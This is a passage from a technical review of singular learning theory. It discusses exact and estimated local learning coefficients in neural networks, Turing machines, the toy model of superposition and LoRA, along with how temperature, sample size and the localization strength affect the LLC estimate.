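The result on crossings described earlier shows that it often does not. That result comes from a later note by Graziani, which also gives exact values. As before, d is the number of weights minus the dimension of the network's symmetry group, which includes one rescaling for each hidden neuron. With two inputs, two hidden layers of width two and two outputs, there are 12 weights and 4 rescalings, so d = 8. A parameter is "good" if the derivative of the map from weights to functions has rank d there. If every real parameter that computes the true function is good, then λ = d/2 and m = 1, as at a typical function.

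Near a good parameter, K behaves like a sum of d squares in suitable coordinates. At one exceptional singularity with d = 8, Graziani can list all the optimal parameters. They form three families, with symmetries relating the parameters within each family. All of them are good, so λ = d/2 = 4 throughout the optimal set.

The condition must hold at every real parameter that computes the function, which is hard to check. For some larger architectures, Graziani knows only some of these parameters and so gets only the bound λ ≤ d/2. If the rank drops to r at one of these parameters in the interior of the parameter space, the earlier bound of (d + r)/4 shows that λ is below d/2 but doesn't give its exact value.

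The condition holds automatically for two kinds of network, provided the true function lies outside the closure of the set of functions that smaller networks can compute. The first kind has the high powers that Kohn and colleagues require. The second has a single hidden layer, no wider than the input and no narrower than the output, with an activation of at least the third power. A quadratic activation also works if the hidden layer and the output have the same width.

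None of these results gives exact local coefficients for transformers, or for general networks with several hidden layers and activations such as tanh or swish. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that the only known general method for finding exact values is to resolve the singularities, which is intractable for most models.

### Programs as parameters

The local coefficient can also differ between computer programs that solve the same problem. Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, study Turing machines. Each machine is defined by a table that lists a symbol to write, a next state and a direction to move for each internal state and symbol read. They replace every entry with a probability distribution over the possible entries, so the tables form a continuous space with the ordinary machines at its corners. A universal machine simulates the table for a fixed number of steps and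 draws a new sample each time it consults an entry.

The data are inputs with their correct yes-or-no answers. Every ordinary machine that answers all of them correctly is an optimal parameter. After a small amount of smoothing, K lies between two positive multiples of the average squared probability of a wrong answer, so λ depends on how errors in the table affect the answers. As the amount of data grows, an increasing share of the posterior probability lies near machines with lower coefficients, although all these machines give the same answers.

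Error correction lowers the coefficient, at least when the model allows only certain errors. Suppose it allows d kinds of error, and no combination of up to C of them changes an answer. The probability of a wrong answer then has no terms of degree C or lower, so its square has none below degree 2(C+1). Errors with probabilities up to about ε^(1/(2(C+1))) stay within tolerance, and

λ ≤ d/(2(C+1)).

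The restriction on errors is necessary because no machine can correct an error in the last state it writes.

One of their examples is a machine that accepts strings of the letters A and B if they contain an A. It has three symbols, counting the blank, and two states, so 30 kinds of error are possible. When the machine runs for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters, 24 of these errors cannot change any answer if they occur alone. If the model allows only these 24, then C = 1 and λ ≤ 6, compared with 12 for a regular model of the same size. If it allows all 30, the probability of a wrong answer has first-order terms in at most six coordinates. The earlier argument with a box of unequal sides then gives λ ≤ 6/2 + 24/4 = 9, compared with 15 for a regular model.

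Murfet and Troiani calculate λ exactly for a model that allows only one kind of error, in which the machine fails with probability w to switch to the accepting state when it reads an A. Only the answer for the string BA then changes at first order in w. The average squared probability of a wrong answer is w²/6 plus higher-order terms, so λ = 1/2. A second machine, which solves the same problem with a different table, also has λ = 1/2 for this error, so this value does not distinguish the two programs.

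## Local minima that are not global minima

Every exact value so far is for a parameter that reproduces the true distribution. Training may end at a local minimum w* that does not, where K(w*) > 0. The volume definition still works there because K(w) − K(w*) is analytic and nonnegative on a small ball around w*, and these are the only conditions that resolution of singularities requires.

The coefficient at a parameter can change with the truth, even though the model around that parameter stays the same. Take a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean 1 + w² − w³. If the true mean is 1, then w = 0 reproduces the truth, K is close to ½w⁴ nearby, and λ = 1/4. If the true mean is 0, the model can still represent the truth, at w ≈ 1.47, but w = 0 remains a local minimum. Near it,

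K = ½(1 + w² − w³)² ≈ ½ + w²,

so λ = 1/2. A small shift in the mean now moves the model further from a truth that it already misses, so the shift enters K at first order and not squared. For the same reason, the Hessian of K no longer has to equal the Fisher matrix. Here the Hessian at w = 0 is 2 and the Fisher information is 0.

### Relatively finite variance

The free energy form needs a condition on the noise in the training loss. Let

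r(x, w) = log[p(x|w*)/p(x|w)],

which is how much the loss of w exceeds the loss of w* on a single observation x. Its mean under the truth is K(w) − K(w*). Relatively finite variance, as Lau and colleagues state it, requires two things of the ball. All parameters with the minimal loss must give the same distribution, a property known as essential uniqueness. There must also be a constant c > 0 such that

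E[r] ≥ c E[r²]

for every w in the ball. This inequality makes the noise vanish wherever the excess loss vanishes. It also implies essential uniqueness: if w has the same loss as w*, then E[r] = 0, so E[r²] = 0, and the two parameters assign the same density to almost every observation.

When w* reproduces the truth, essential uniqueness is automatic, because the divergence is zero only for identical distributions. The inequality then takes one more step. Since p(x|w) = q(x)e^(−r) and densities integrate to 1, the mean of e^(−r) is 1, and therefore

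K(w) = E[r] = E[r + e^(−r) − 1].

The function r + e^(−r) − 1 is close to r²/2 for small r, and it is at least 0.36r² for r between −1 and 1. If r is bounded, K(w) is therefore at least a constant times E[r²]. If r is unbounded, this bound requires some control of the tails. At a minimum where the model does not match the true distribution, the mean of e^(−r) need not be 1, so the argument fails.

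The condition itself may still hold. In the example with true mean 0, E[r] is about w² near w = 0, while E[r²] is only about 2w⁴.

### A circle of equally good distributions

A Gaussian model in three dimensions shows how the condition can fail. Its covariance is the identity and its mean is (cos w, sin w, t). The truth has the same covariance and is centered at zero. Then

K = ½(1 + t²),

which has its minimum, ½, everywhere on the circle t = 0. The excess is t²/2, so the volume definition gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1 at every point of the circle.

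The points of the circle are equally far from the truth but give different distributions. For the points (0, 0) and (w, 0), r has mean zero while E[r²] = 2 − 2cos w, so no constant c can satisfy the inequality, however small the ball.

To see what this does to the free energy, look at the sample mean. Its component in the plane of the circle has some length A/√n and some direction θ. Both are random, with A averaging about 1.25 for every n. On the circle, the training loss satisfies

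nL_n(w, 0) = C_n − √n A cos(w − θ),

where C_n does not depend on w. Points in the direction of the sample mean fit the data better than the others by an amount of order √n, although all have the same population loss. In a ball of radius ρ around w* = (0, 0), the free energy is

F_n = nL_n(w*) − √n G + κ log n + a bounded remainder,

where G is A times the difference between the largest value of cos(w − θ) in the ball and its value at w*. With a ball of radius 0.1 and 10,000 samples, √n G averages about 8, while ½ log n is 4.6. A smaller ball makes G smaller but never zero, so √n G eventually exceeds any multiple of log n.

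The coefficient κ is 3/4 rather than 1/2 if the direction θ falls inside the ball's arc, and 1 if it falls outside, because the noise confines the posterior to a shrinking part of the arc. The volume exponent and the free energy therefore no longer give the same number.

If w ranges over the whole circle, the average free energy is about nL(w*) − 1.25√n. Each new data point raises it by the average loss of the Bayesian prediction, so that loss is about 0.63/√n below the minimum of L, whereas under the usual law it would be λ/n above. This happens because the Bayesian prediction averages over neighboring points of the circle, and the average of their means lies inside the circle, closer to the truth than any single parameter's mean.

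*Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020) studies this situation in general and finds a free energy term that is missing from the earlier theory. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, defined a "renormalizable condition" on the estimation problem and proved that the usual learning curve follows from it, even if no parameter reproduces the truth. The circle has a different learning curve, so it cannot satisfy this condition.

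The circle is a global minimum of a misspecified model, meaning one that does not contain the truth. If the radius is instead 1 + s² − s³, where s is a further parameter, the model contains the truth at s ≈ 1.47. The circle at s = 0 is then only a local minimum, but the free energy near it still has its √n term. This problem arises when different distributions tie at a minimum, whether local or global. Symmetries of a network's weights do not cause it because they leave the network's outputs unchanged.

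### Comparing two minima

Suppose that two minima a and b have separate neighborhoods, each satisfying relatively finite variance. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the logarithm of the posterior odds of a against b as

n[L_n(b) − L_n(a)] + [λ(b) − λ(a)] log n,

plus terms of order log log n. Suppose b has the lower loss and the higher coefficient. Let ΔL be the amount by which its loss is lower and Δλ the amount by which its coefficient is higher. If n is small, most of the posterior mass lies near a, and if n is large, most of it lies near b. The switch comes where nΔL and Δλ log n are about equal.

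The rule that the lower coefficient prevails at equal loss requires equal training losses, not just equal population losses. When a and b give different distributions, n times the difference in training loss generally fluctuates by an amount of order √n, which outweighs Δλ log n. The same problem arose with the circle, but here it involves two separate points instead of a curve. Wang and Murfet avoid it in their experiment on transformers that classify strings of brackets, because the networks can learn either to check the nesting or just to count the brackets, and both algorithms achieve perfect training loss.

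### Polygons in the toy model of superposition

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, made this comparison in a small network where some of the coefficients are known exactly. The network computes

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The model compresses six input features into two hidden numbers and is trained to reconstruct all six from them. Storing more features than there are hidden dimensions is called "superposition". The weight matrix W has two rows and six columns, and the bias vector b has six entries, so there are 18 parameters. In each input, one randomly chosen feature has a value between 0 and 1 and the others are zero. The loss L is the mean squared reconstruction error. Each column of W represents one feature as a point in the plane.

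Chen and colleagues derived an exact formula for L, with different expressions depending on which ReLUs switch on. They then searched for critical points, where the gradient is zero, among arrangements in which k columns form a regular polygon and the others are zero. If all k columns have the same length and the same bias, the problem reduces to two polynomial equations in the length and bias. Solving them numerically gives a length of 1.170 and a bias of −0.282 for the 5-gon, and 1.321 and −0.618 for the 6-gon. Some variants have the same polygon but different biases. In the 5⁺-gon, for example, the unused feature has a bias of 1/12, so the network always outputs 1/12 for it. For six features they list 18 families of critical points, but do not say the list is complete.

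| Critical point | Flat directions | λ | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 4 | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | 1 | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 1 | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

All three are local minima. The loss is constant along some flat directions and rises quadratically in every other direction, so λ is half the number of non-flat directions. Rotating the whole polygon is one flat direction. The 5-gon has three more, because small changes in the unused feature's column and bias have no effect while its output stays off. None of these changes alters the network's output on any input that can occur, so essential uniqueness holds near each minimum.

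The 5-gon's flat region has an edge with a downward slope beyond it. If the unused column is zero and its bias b₆ turns positive, the loss changes by

b₆² − b₆/6,

which is negative until b₆ reaches 1/6 and lowest at 1/12, the 5⁺-gon. No barrier separates the two minima. At a 5-gon with b₆ = −0.01, a ball around the parameter must therefore have a radius below 0.01, even though λ is 7 there as it is elsewhere in the flat region.

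The 4-gons are harder to analyze because their columns meet at right angles, where some of the ReLUs switch, so the loss is not analytic there. The standard 4-gon, whose two unused features have negative biases, is still a local minimum because each unused feature adds at least 1/18 to the loss at all nearby parameters, and the other four features add nothing at the 4-gon itself. Its λ is unknown when there are more than four features, and Chen and colleagues use a sampling estimate of 5.3. If all biases are so negative that no output ever switches on, the loss is 1/3 throughout a neighborhood, so λ = 0.

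### From five corners to six

Going from the 5-gon to the 6-gon lowers the loss by 0.02055 and raises the coefficient by 1.5. The two terms balance when

0.02055 n = 1.5 log n,

which gives n ≈ 445. Chen and colleagues also include a constant for the prior, which is a standard normal distribution on each parameter. The 6-gon has larger weights and biases, so the prior density is lower there, by a factor of e^2.75. This moves the predicted switch to n = 601.

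They tested the prediction by sampling from the posterior with a Markov chain method, running six chains on each of ten datasets per sample size. They classified the sampled parameters by the number of corners in the convex hull of the columns and by the number of positive biases. The most common shape changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between n = 600 and n = 700. Below about n = 400, many sampled parameters were too far from any known critical point to classify reliably. At n = 4,000, the chains rarely left the region where they started, so the method no longer worked.

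The agreement is closer than the calculation justifies. The likelihood printed by Chen and colleagues includes a factor of ½ that L omits. If their sampler used that factor, nΔL is halved and the same calculation predicts a switch near 1,300. Their constant also leaves out the curvature at the two minima and the amount of prior probability in the 5-gon's flat region.

Ties between different distributions also matter here. Chen and colleagues assume relatively finite variance in each region of parameter space, but their region for the 5-gon contains six versions of it, each omitting a different feature, with the same population loss but different outputs. In any dataset, one feature is by chance rarer or weaker than the others, and the version that omits it fits best. Its nL_n is lower than that of a 5-gon that omits a fixed feature by about 0.23√n on average. At n = 600 the difference is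 5.5, twice the constant for the prior.

The experiment therefore supports the prediction that a switch occurs at a sample size in the hundreds, but not the precise value of 601. Results for smaller networks also support the formula. With five features, the posterior moves from the 4-gon to the 5-gon as n grows. As the formula predicts, the 4⁺-gon never holds the most mass, although its loss is lower than the 4-gon's.

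### Gradient training

Chen and colleagues also trained the network with stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 samples. Some runs started near a 4-gon, and 400 others started from parameters sampled from the posterior at n = 100. The loss typically stayed on one plateau and then dropped suddenly to another, and the plateaus matched the losses of the known critical points. Chen and colleagues list eight kinds of transition, including a sequence from a 4⁺-gon to a 5-gon to a 5⁺-gon. In all eight, the loss fell and the estimated coefficient rose.

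They never observed gradient training move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although this is the clearest transition in the posterior. They suggest that such a move may be very unlikely at each step, and note that two regions can be far apart or separated by a high barrier. Training did move from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, with no barrier between them, but the two leading terms of the free energy favor the 5⁺-gon only above about 1,600 samples, more than these runs used. The posterior masses therefore do not determine which transitions training makes.

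Chen and colleagues propose a weaker connection, the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", that for each transition in training, there is some sample size n at which the posterior switches between the same two regions. Their calculations support this for six of the eight transitions and are inconclusive for the other two, whose posterior switches would occur at small n. The test is lenient because, ignoring constants, any move that lowers the loss and raises λ has such a sample size. Since the transitions they study all lower the loss, the hypothesis mostly amounts to the prediction that λ rises.

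Training can also go the other way, toward a lower coefficient. In grokking, a network that has memorized its training data suddenly begins to generalize after much further training. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* describes this as a move between two minima with almost no training loss, from the one with the higher coefficient to the one with the lower. The dataset stays fixed, so a change in n cannot explain when the move happens. The paper derives formulas for λ to rank the two minima and attributes the timing to the optimizer. Its estimates of λ, computed from the training data during training, track the onset of generalization. However, a network between two plateaus is usually not at a minimum, so the comparison of free energies does not apply to it directly.

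## Finite samples, temperature and soft localization

Measurements of λ(w*) never reach the limit that defines it. They use a finite sample and a posterior at some temperature, and in large networks a Gaussian factor centered at w* replaces the ball. They therefore give a value at one particular scale, which may be close to λ(w*) or far from it.

### The coefficient at a finite scale

The effective learning coefficient at tolerance ε is the slope

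λ_vol(ε) = d log V(ε)/d log ε,

which tends to λ(w*) as ε goes to zero. The slopes given earlier for products of squared weights are values of this function. They approached their limit slowly because of a logarithm. A slope can also stay near one value over a wide range of tolerances and then move to another. Take the one-parameter loss

L(w) = a w² + w⁴, with a = 0.01.

The minimum at w = 0 is regular, so λ = 1/2. But the quadratic term is the larger one only where w² is below a, which means at losses below about a². At higher losses w⁴ dominates, and for w⁴ alone the coefficient is 1/4. Solving for the width of the region with L < ε gives

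λ_vol(ε) = ¼ [1 + a/√(a² + 4ε)].

At ε = a² the slope is still only 0.36. It reaches 0.49 when ε is about fifty times smaller than a².

Sampling leads to a thermal version of the same quantity. Let K stand in for the training loss, write t for nβ, and let E_t be the average over the density proportional to exp(−tK(w))φ(w). Then

λ_th(t) = t · E_t[K(w) − K(w*)].

This is the slope of −log Z(t) against log t. It is also a weighted average of λ_vol(ε) over all tolerances, with weights V(ε)e^(−tε), which follows from substituting εV′(ε) = λ_vol(ε)V(ε) into the integral for the average loss. The weights peak near ε = λ/t. In a small model this is close to 1/t, but in a network with λ = 1,000 and nβ = 10,000, the sampled parameters have an average excess loss of 0.1.

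The two versions nearly agree for the example with a = 0.01. The last column gives the sample size n at which nβ has the stated value for the usual choice β = 1/log n.

| ε | λ_vol(ε) | nβ | λ_th(nβ) | Sample size n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.26 | 10² | 0.27 | 650 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.36 | 10⁴ | 0.37 | 117,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.495 | 10⁶ | 0.493 | 17 million |

### From the free energy to the LLC estimate

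The local free energy is approximately nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n. Subtracting nL_n(w*) and dividing by log n gives what Lau and colleagues call the idealized estimator of λ(w*). This estimator is impractical because it is difficult to keep a sampler inside a ball with a hard boundary, and because the free energy is the logarithm of an integral over a space with perhaps millions of dimensions.

For the first problem, Lau and colleagues replace the ball with a Gaussian centered at w*. The localized, tempered posterior is proportional to

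exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²),

so a larger γ holds the samples closer to w*.

Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) solves the second problem by replacing the integral with an average at a single temperature. Let F_n(β) be minus the logarithm of the integral of exp(−nβL_n(w)) over the prior, so that F_n(0) = 0 and F_n(1) is the free energy F_n. The derivative of F_n(β) is the posterior average of nL_n at inverse temperature β, so F_n is the mean of these averages over all β between 0 and 1. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) explains that, by the mean value theorem, the average at one particular β equals F_n exactly.

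Watanabe calls this β the optimal inverse temperature. Its exact value depends on the data, the model, the prior and the truth, but its leading behavior is simple. The average of nL_n at inverse temperature β is about nL_n(w_0) + λ/β, and the free energy is about nL_n(w_0) + λ log n. The two agree when β = 1/log n. Applying this to the localized posterior gives the LLC estimate:

λ̂(w*) = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n,

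where E is the average over the localized, tempered posterior. (Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, print 1/β in place of the factor β.) Lau and colleagues compute the average with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a sampler that takes gradient steps on small batches of data and adds Gaussian noise to each step.

The high temperature reduces the influence of noise in the training loss. In a regular model with d parameters, the average of nL_n exceeds its value at the true optimum w_0 by d/(2β) minus half a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom. At β = 1 this difference averages zero whatever d is. At β = 1/log n, multiplying the difference by β gives d/2 with an average relative error of 1/log n, or about 7 percent at a million samples. This error disappears if w* is the minimum of the training loss instead of w_0. Estimating at a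 trained parameter therefore improves the estimate in a regular model, although Lau and colleagues were concerned that it uses the same data twice.

In a singular model the estimate may have further noise. Watanabe's expansion of the average of nL_n contains a term U_n√(λ/(2β)), where U_n is random with mean zero and does not grow with n. This term shifts the estimate by U_n√(λ/(2 log n)). With λ = 10 and a million samples, a U_n of 1 shifts the estimate by 0.6. More data reduces this error very slowly, because it shrinks only as 1/√(log n).

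WBIC also has no log log n term, so it overestimates the free energy when the multiplicity is above 1. The LLC estimate is then too low, as shown earlier.

### Which directions the estimate includes

Near a quadratic minimum, one can calculate exactly how the Gaussian pull changes the estimate. Suppose that the training loss rises by ½hu² along some direction, where h is the curvature. The localized posterior is then Gaussian in u with variance 1/(nβh + γ), and the average rise in loss is ½h/(nβh + γ). Multiplying by nβ gives this direction's contribution:

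½ · nβh/(nβh + γ).

If h is far above γ/(nβ), the contribution is close to 1/2, as in the theory. At h = γ/(nβ) it is 1/4, and at a tenth of that curvature it is 0.045. The estimate therefore leaves out directions whose curvature is well below the cutoff γ/(nβ), although λ(w*) includes every direction in which the loss curves at all. Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 for an image classifier trained on the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. With β = 1/log n, the cutoff is about 0.0002.

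Weak directions can still make a large total contribution if there are many of them. For example, ten million directions with curvatures of one percent of the cutoff contribute only 0.005 each, but about 50,000 in total.

Only the ratio γ/(nβ) matters in this formula, so increasing β has the same effect as weakening the pull. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) likewise describes β as a cutoff. In its analysis, a larger β adds the contributions of rarer bigrams (pairs of consecutive tokens) to the estimate. The paper notes that researchers working on transformers have varied β mainly to choose a sampler setting, and have done little to study what varying it reveals.

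The Gaussian pull must be weaker in directions without curvature. If the loss grows like w^(2k), the posterior without the pull has a width of about (nβ)^(−1/(2k)), and the pull leaves the posterior unchanged only if γ is well below (nβ)^(1/k). For w⁴ at nβ = 10,000, this threshold is 100. The true coefficient is 0.25, and the estimate is 0.24 for γ = 10, 0.18 for γ = 100 and 0.02 for γ = 1,000.

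The pull also affects losses with a multiplicity above 1. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) separates the limiting coefficient from the target that the Gaussian sets at finite temperature, and notes that in a model with m = 2 the slow convergence also depends on the width of the Gaussian. The loss x²y² shows the size of the effect. Rescaling both coordinates by √γ shows that the estimate depends on nβ and γ only through nβ/γ². When this ratio is large, the estimate is approximately

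½ − 1/(log(nβ/γ²) + 2.2).

At nβ = 10⁶, the value is 0.44 for γ = 1, 0.41 for γ = 10 and 0.35 for γ = 100. A tenfold change in the pull γ has as much effect here as a hundredfold change in nβ.

Researchers choose γ by trial. Lau and colleagues recommend values between 1 and 10 when the sampler is unstable, and warn that at much larger values the pull overwhelms the gradient of the loss. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) chooses γ from a range where small changes do not affect the estimate. By the quadratic formula, such a plateau exists only if few directions have curvatures near the cutoff. If curvatures were spread over a wide range, with 20 directions for every factor of ten, raising γ tenfold would lower the estimate by 10, whatever the initial value of γ.

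### The conjecture about γ

Lau and colleagues show that the free energy with the Gaussian pull has an expansion of the usual form, with some coefficient λ̃(w*) in front of log n. They conjecture that λ̃(w*) equals λ(w*) under certain conditions on γ, but leave the proof and the exact conditions to future work. No proof seems to have appeared since. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) still describes the Gaussian version as an approximation to the local free energy whose quality depends on γ.

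A fixed γ does not keep the free energy local as n grows, because the Gaussian is then a smooth prior that is positive everywhere, and such a prior does not affect the coefficient of log n. The most degenerate of the lowest-loss parameters in the whole space determines that coefficient. The penalty for a parameter at distance r stays at γr²/2, while the gain from a lower loss or a lower coefficient grows with n.

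In the earlier example K = (x − 1)²(x² + y²)⁴, the local coefficient is 1/2 at w* = (1, 0) and 1/4 at the origin, one unit away. With γ = 1 and nβ = 10,000, the neighborhood of the origin has about eight times the posterior mass of the line x = 1. With γ = 20, the two masses do not become equal until nβ is about 2 × 10¹⁵. In general, to exclude an equally good parameter at distance r whose coefficient is lower by Δλ, γ must be larger than about 2Δλ log(nβ)/r².

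So γ must grow somewhat faster than log n, but more slowly than any power of n, since the flattest directions require it to stay below (nβ)^(1/k). If w* is a global minimum of L, γ = (log n)² meets both requirements once n is large enough, but it can be too large at real sample sizes. At a million samples, (log n)² is 191, while a direction in which the loss grows like w⁸ needs a γ well below 16.

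If some parameter at distance r has a loss lower than L(w*) by Δ, the two requirements conflict. The lower loss raises its log posterior density by nβΔ relative to w*, so keeping the posterior near w* requires γ to exceed 2nβΔ/r². The cutoff γ/(nβ) is then at least 2Δ/r², however large n is. A direction of curvature h contributes at most ½h/(h + 2Δ/r²), which is less than 1/2. No choice of γ therefore gives the full λ(w*) at a non-global quadratic minimum, at least for a sampler that explores the whole space. A proof of the conjecture would need an assumption about the rest of the landscape, or a bounded region that excludes lower losses.

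In practice, samplers start at w* and take a few thousand to tens of thousands of steps. They may never reach a distant minimum, even if it holds nearly all of the posterior mass. Much of the localization then comes from the length of the run and the height of the barriers, neither of which appears in the formula for the estimate.

### Heat capacity and thermal noise

Physicists had studied scale-dependent coefficients of this kind before the LLC estimate existed. In statistical physics, the heat capacity measures how fast a system's average energy rises with temperature. If the energy is nL_n and the temperature is 1/β, it equals

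β² Var(nL_n),

where the variance is over the tempered posterior. For a quadratic loss, each curved direction contributes 1/2 at every temperature.

*On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017) introduced a statistical counterpart, the "learning capacity", which measures how fast predictive performance improves with sample size. For a regular model and a large sample, it equals half the number of parameters, and Watanabe's coefficient replaces that value when the model is singular. In *Learning Capacity*, Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023) measured it in deep networks as a function of sample size. It was a tiny fraction of the parameter count and leveled off at very small and very large samples, with a transition in between. Lau and colleagues describe it as a version of the learning coefficient at finite n.

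Jules, Brener and colleagues (2023), in *Charting the Topography of the Neural Network Landscape with Thermal-Like Noise*, used temperature to probe the neighborhood of a single minimum. They trained a network with 900 parameters to fit random labels on 300 data points in three classes. Starting from the minimum, they ran gradient descent with added random noise of known strength until the loss settled around a steady value. Their temperature T corresponds to 1/(nβ), and they used no Gaussian pull. The average loss rose in proportion to T, as it would in a quadratic bowl with 20 to 60 curved directions. The implied number of curved directions fell slightly as T increased.

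However, the loss was not quadratic. When Jules and colleagues computed the Hessian at 1,000 points along the sampled paths, its eigenvalues grew in proportion to T. They attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, which rises exponentially at the edge of a flat region. An exponential's second derivative is proportional to the exponential itself, so where the loss is about T, the curvature is also proportional to T. The Hessian at the minimum would therefore have missed most of the directions found by sampling. This result also affects the cutoff, because if h is proportional to 1/(nβ), then nβh stays constant, and increasing nβ at a fixed γ does not bring more of these directions into the LLC estimate.

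In *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, Sean Plummer (2026) proposes responses to temperature as finite-sample counterparts of the learning coefficient. The proposal uses the identity that the derivative of any posterior average with respect to β equals the covariance of the averaged quantity with the log-likelihood. Plummer sampled three small models over a wide range of temperatures: a mixture of two Gaussians, a regression with a low-rank matrix, and a network with ten hidden units. In each, a structural quantity such as the effective number of active units changed with β, and its fluctuations peaked around the change. The experiments show that temperature can reveal changes in structure, but they do not test the estimate of λ, because Plummer did not measure λ or compare any response with a known value.

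Peaks also make it harder to use heat capacity as an effective coefficient. At n ≈ 445, where the simple prediction puts the switch between the 5-gon and the 6-gon, the two minima differ by about 9.1 in nL. A posterior split evenly between them would add 9.1²/4, or about 21, to the variance of nL, while the coefficients are only 7 and 8.5. The heat capacity there would mostly come from the split between the two regions.

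A companion paper, *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2026), equates the heat capacity with a different constant in Watanabe's theory, the singular fluctuation, which governs the gap between training and test error. Its proof replaces the variance of a sum over data points with the sum of the terms' variances, which leaves out the covariances. In a regular model at β = 1, the variance of the sum is d/2 and the sum of the variances is d, so the claimed identity fails even in that case.

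### Estimates from several temperatures

The heat capacity is the slope of the average of nL_n plotted against 1/β. The LLC estimate measures the same slope under the assumption that the graph is a straight line starting at nL_n(w*). Without noise or a pull, the two are related by

heat capacity = λ_th(t) − dλ_th/d log t,

so they agree only where the effective coefficient does not change with scale. For a w² + w⁴ at nβ = 10,000, the heat capacity is 0.33 and λ_th is 0.37, while the limit is 0.5.

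One can also estimate the slope from averages at several temperatures. Watanabe's two-temperature formula divides the difference between two averages by the difference in 1/β, so it doesn't require the loss at the minimum. Murfet and colleagues fitted a straight line to averages at more than two temperatures. If the graph is curved, both estimates depend on the temperatures chosen.

In *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) address this by fitting a parabola in 1/β and taking its slope at 1/β = log n. They call this the curvature-corrected multi-temperature estimator, where "curvature" refers to the bend in this graph, not the curvature of the loss. The correction makes the result less sensitive to the range of temperatures, but it still estimates the effective coefficient at β = 1/log n. In the example above, a perfect fit would return 0.33 at nβ = 10,000.

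Ferry and colleagues applied the estimator to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a network by adding a product BA of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. Many pairs (A, B) have the same product, so the model is singular. If every relevant change in the product affects the network's output on the data, the model's coefficient is the one that Aoyagi and Watanabe derived for a linear network with one hidden layer. But the layers before and after the adapted one may prevent some changes from affecting the output, which lowers the coefficient.

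For each posterior, they ran four independent sets of 12 inverse temperatures, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1/log n to 10/log n. They fitted the parabola to the six inverse temperatures within a factor of four of 1/log n. Their main sampler was a Langevin method that corrects its numerical errors by accepting or rejecting each step. The stated uncertainty includes half the change in the result when they narrow the window to a factor of two.

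The first experiment used 2,000 responses generated from a linear model whose features came from a random ReLU network with four hidden layers. When the true update had the same rank as the adapter, rank 2, all the estimators agreed with a prediction from the quadratic approximation at the true parameter. Their estimates were below Aoyagi and Watanabe's value, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. When the true update had rank 1 and the adapter rank 8, the estimates were far above the quadratic prediction but still below Aoyagi and Watanabe's value. The excess over the quadratic prediction comes from the surplus ranks, which affect the loss only at higher order.

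They then adapted networks trained on upright handwritten digits to digits rotated by 25 degrees, using 500 images, adapters of rank 8 and γ = 1. Most estimates again matched the quadratic prediction. The exceptions were in the first layer of a ReLU network and the first block of a small transformer. In the transformer, the covariance that determines which changes are detectable from the data had eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude. With such a spread, there may be no clear separation between directions above and below the cutoff, so the estimate can depend on the scale even when every fit is good.

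The largest test used RoBERTa, a 12-layer language model, and 512 sentence pairs. Ferry and colleagues replaced the network by its linear approximation and adapted one attention projection at a time with rank 8. Every estimate was below 256, while Aoyagi and Watanabe's value is 6,112. Much of this gap follows from the sample size. The model has one output per sentence pair, so 512 pairs can constrain at most 512 directions, each contributing about 1/2, which limits the estimate to about 256. The experiment shows differences between layers at this scale, but it cannot show what the coefficient would be for the population loss.

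### Whether the limit matters for a trained network

λ is defined in the limit of zero tolerance, which a trained network never reaches, and arbitrarily small changes to the problem can change its value. For the loss a w² + w⁴, λ is 1/4 if a = 0 and 1/2 if a = 10⁻⁶. No dataset of realistic size could distinguish the two losses, since they differ noticeably only at tolerances around 10⁻¹² and below. The same is true of the 100 tanh units whose coefficient was 50 at some parameters because of curvature too small to detect. One can therefore object that λ(w*) depends on details that have no effect on anything the network does.

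The objection applies to the limit, but much less to the effective coefficient, which changes continuously with a. Nor is the effective coefficient merely a poor approximation to λ. With K in place of the training loss, −log Z(n) grows at the rate λ_th(n)/n, so the total is

−log Z(n) = ∫ λ_th(t)/t dt,

with t running from 0 to n. The free energy at n samples depends on the effective coefficient at every scale up to n and on nothing beyond it. For a Bayesian learner with n samples, the relevant value is the one at nβ = n. The LLC estimate at β = 1/log n measures a coarser scale. With a million samples, nβ is about 72,000.

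One can also vary the scale by changing nβ. If the estimate stays the same while nβ changes by several orders of magnitude, the volume follows a single power law over that range. The power law may change at smaller tolerances, so a plateau does not identify the limit. With a = 10⁻⁶, for example, the estimate would stay near 1/4 until nβ approached 10¹². If the estimate changes steadily instead, no single number describes the neighborhood. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) treats n, β and γ as separate hyperparameters, which makes such a sweep straightforward.

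*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) instead estimates the volume V(ε) itself at a chosen tolerance, rather than its exponent. One reason is that comparing networks in unrelated regions depends on the constant in front of the power law as well as the exponent. The method also needs only a few samples, while a Langevin sampler may need many passes through the data to converge.

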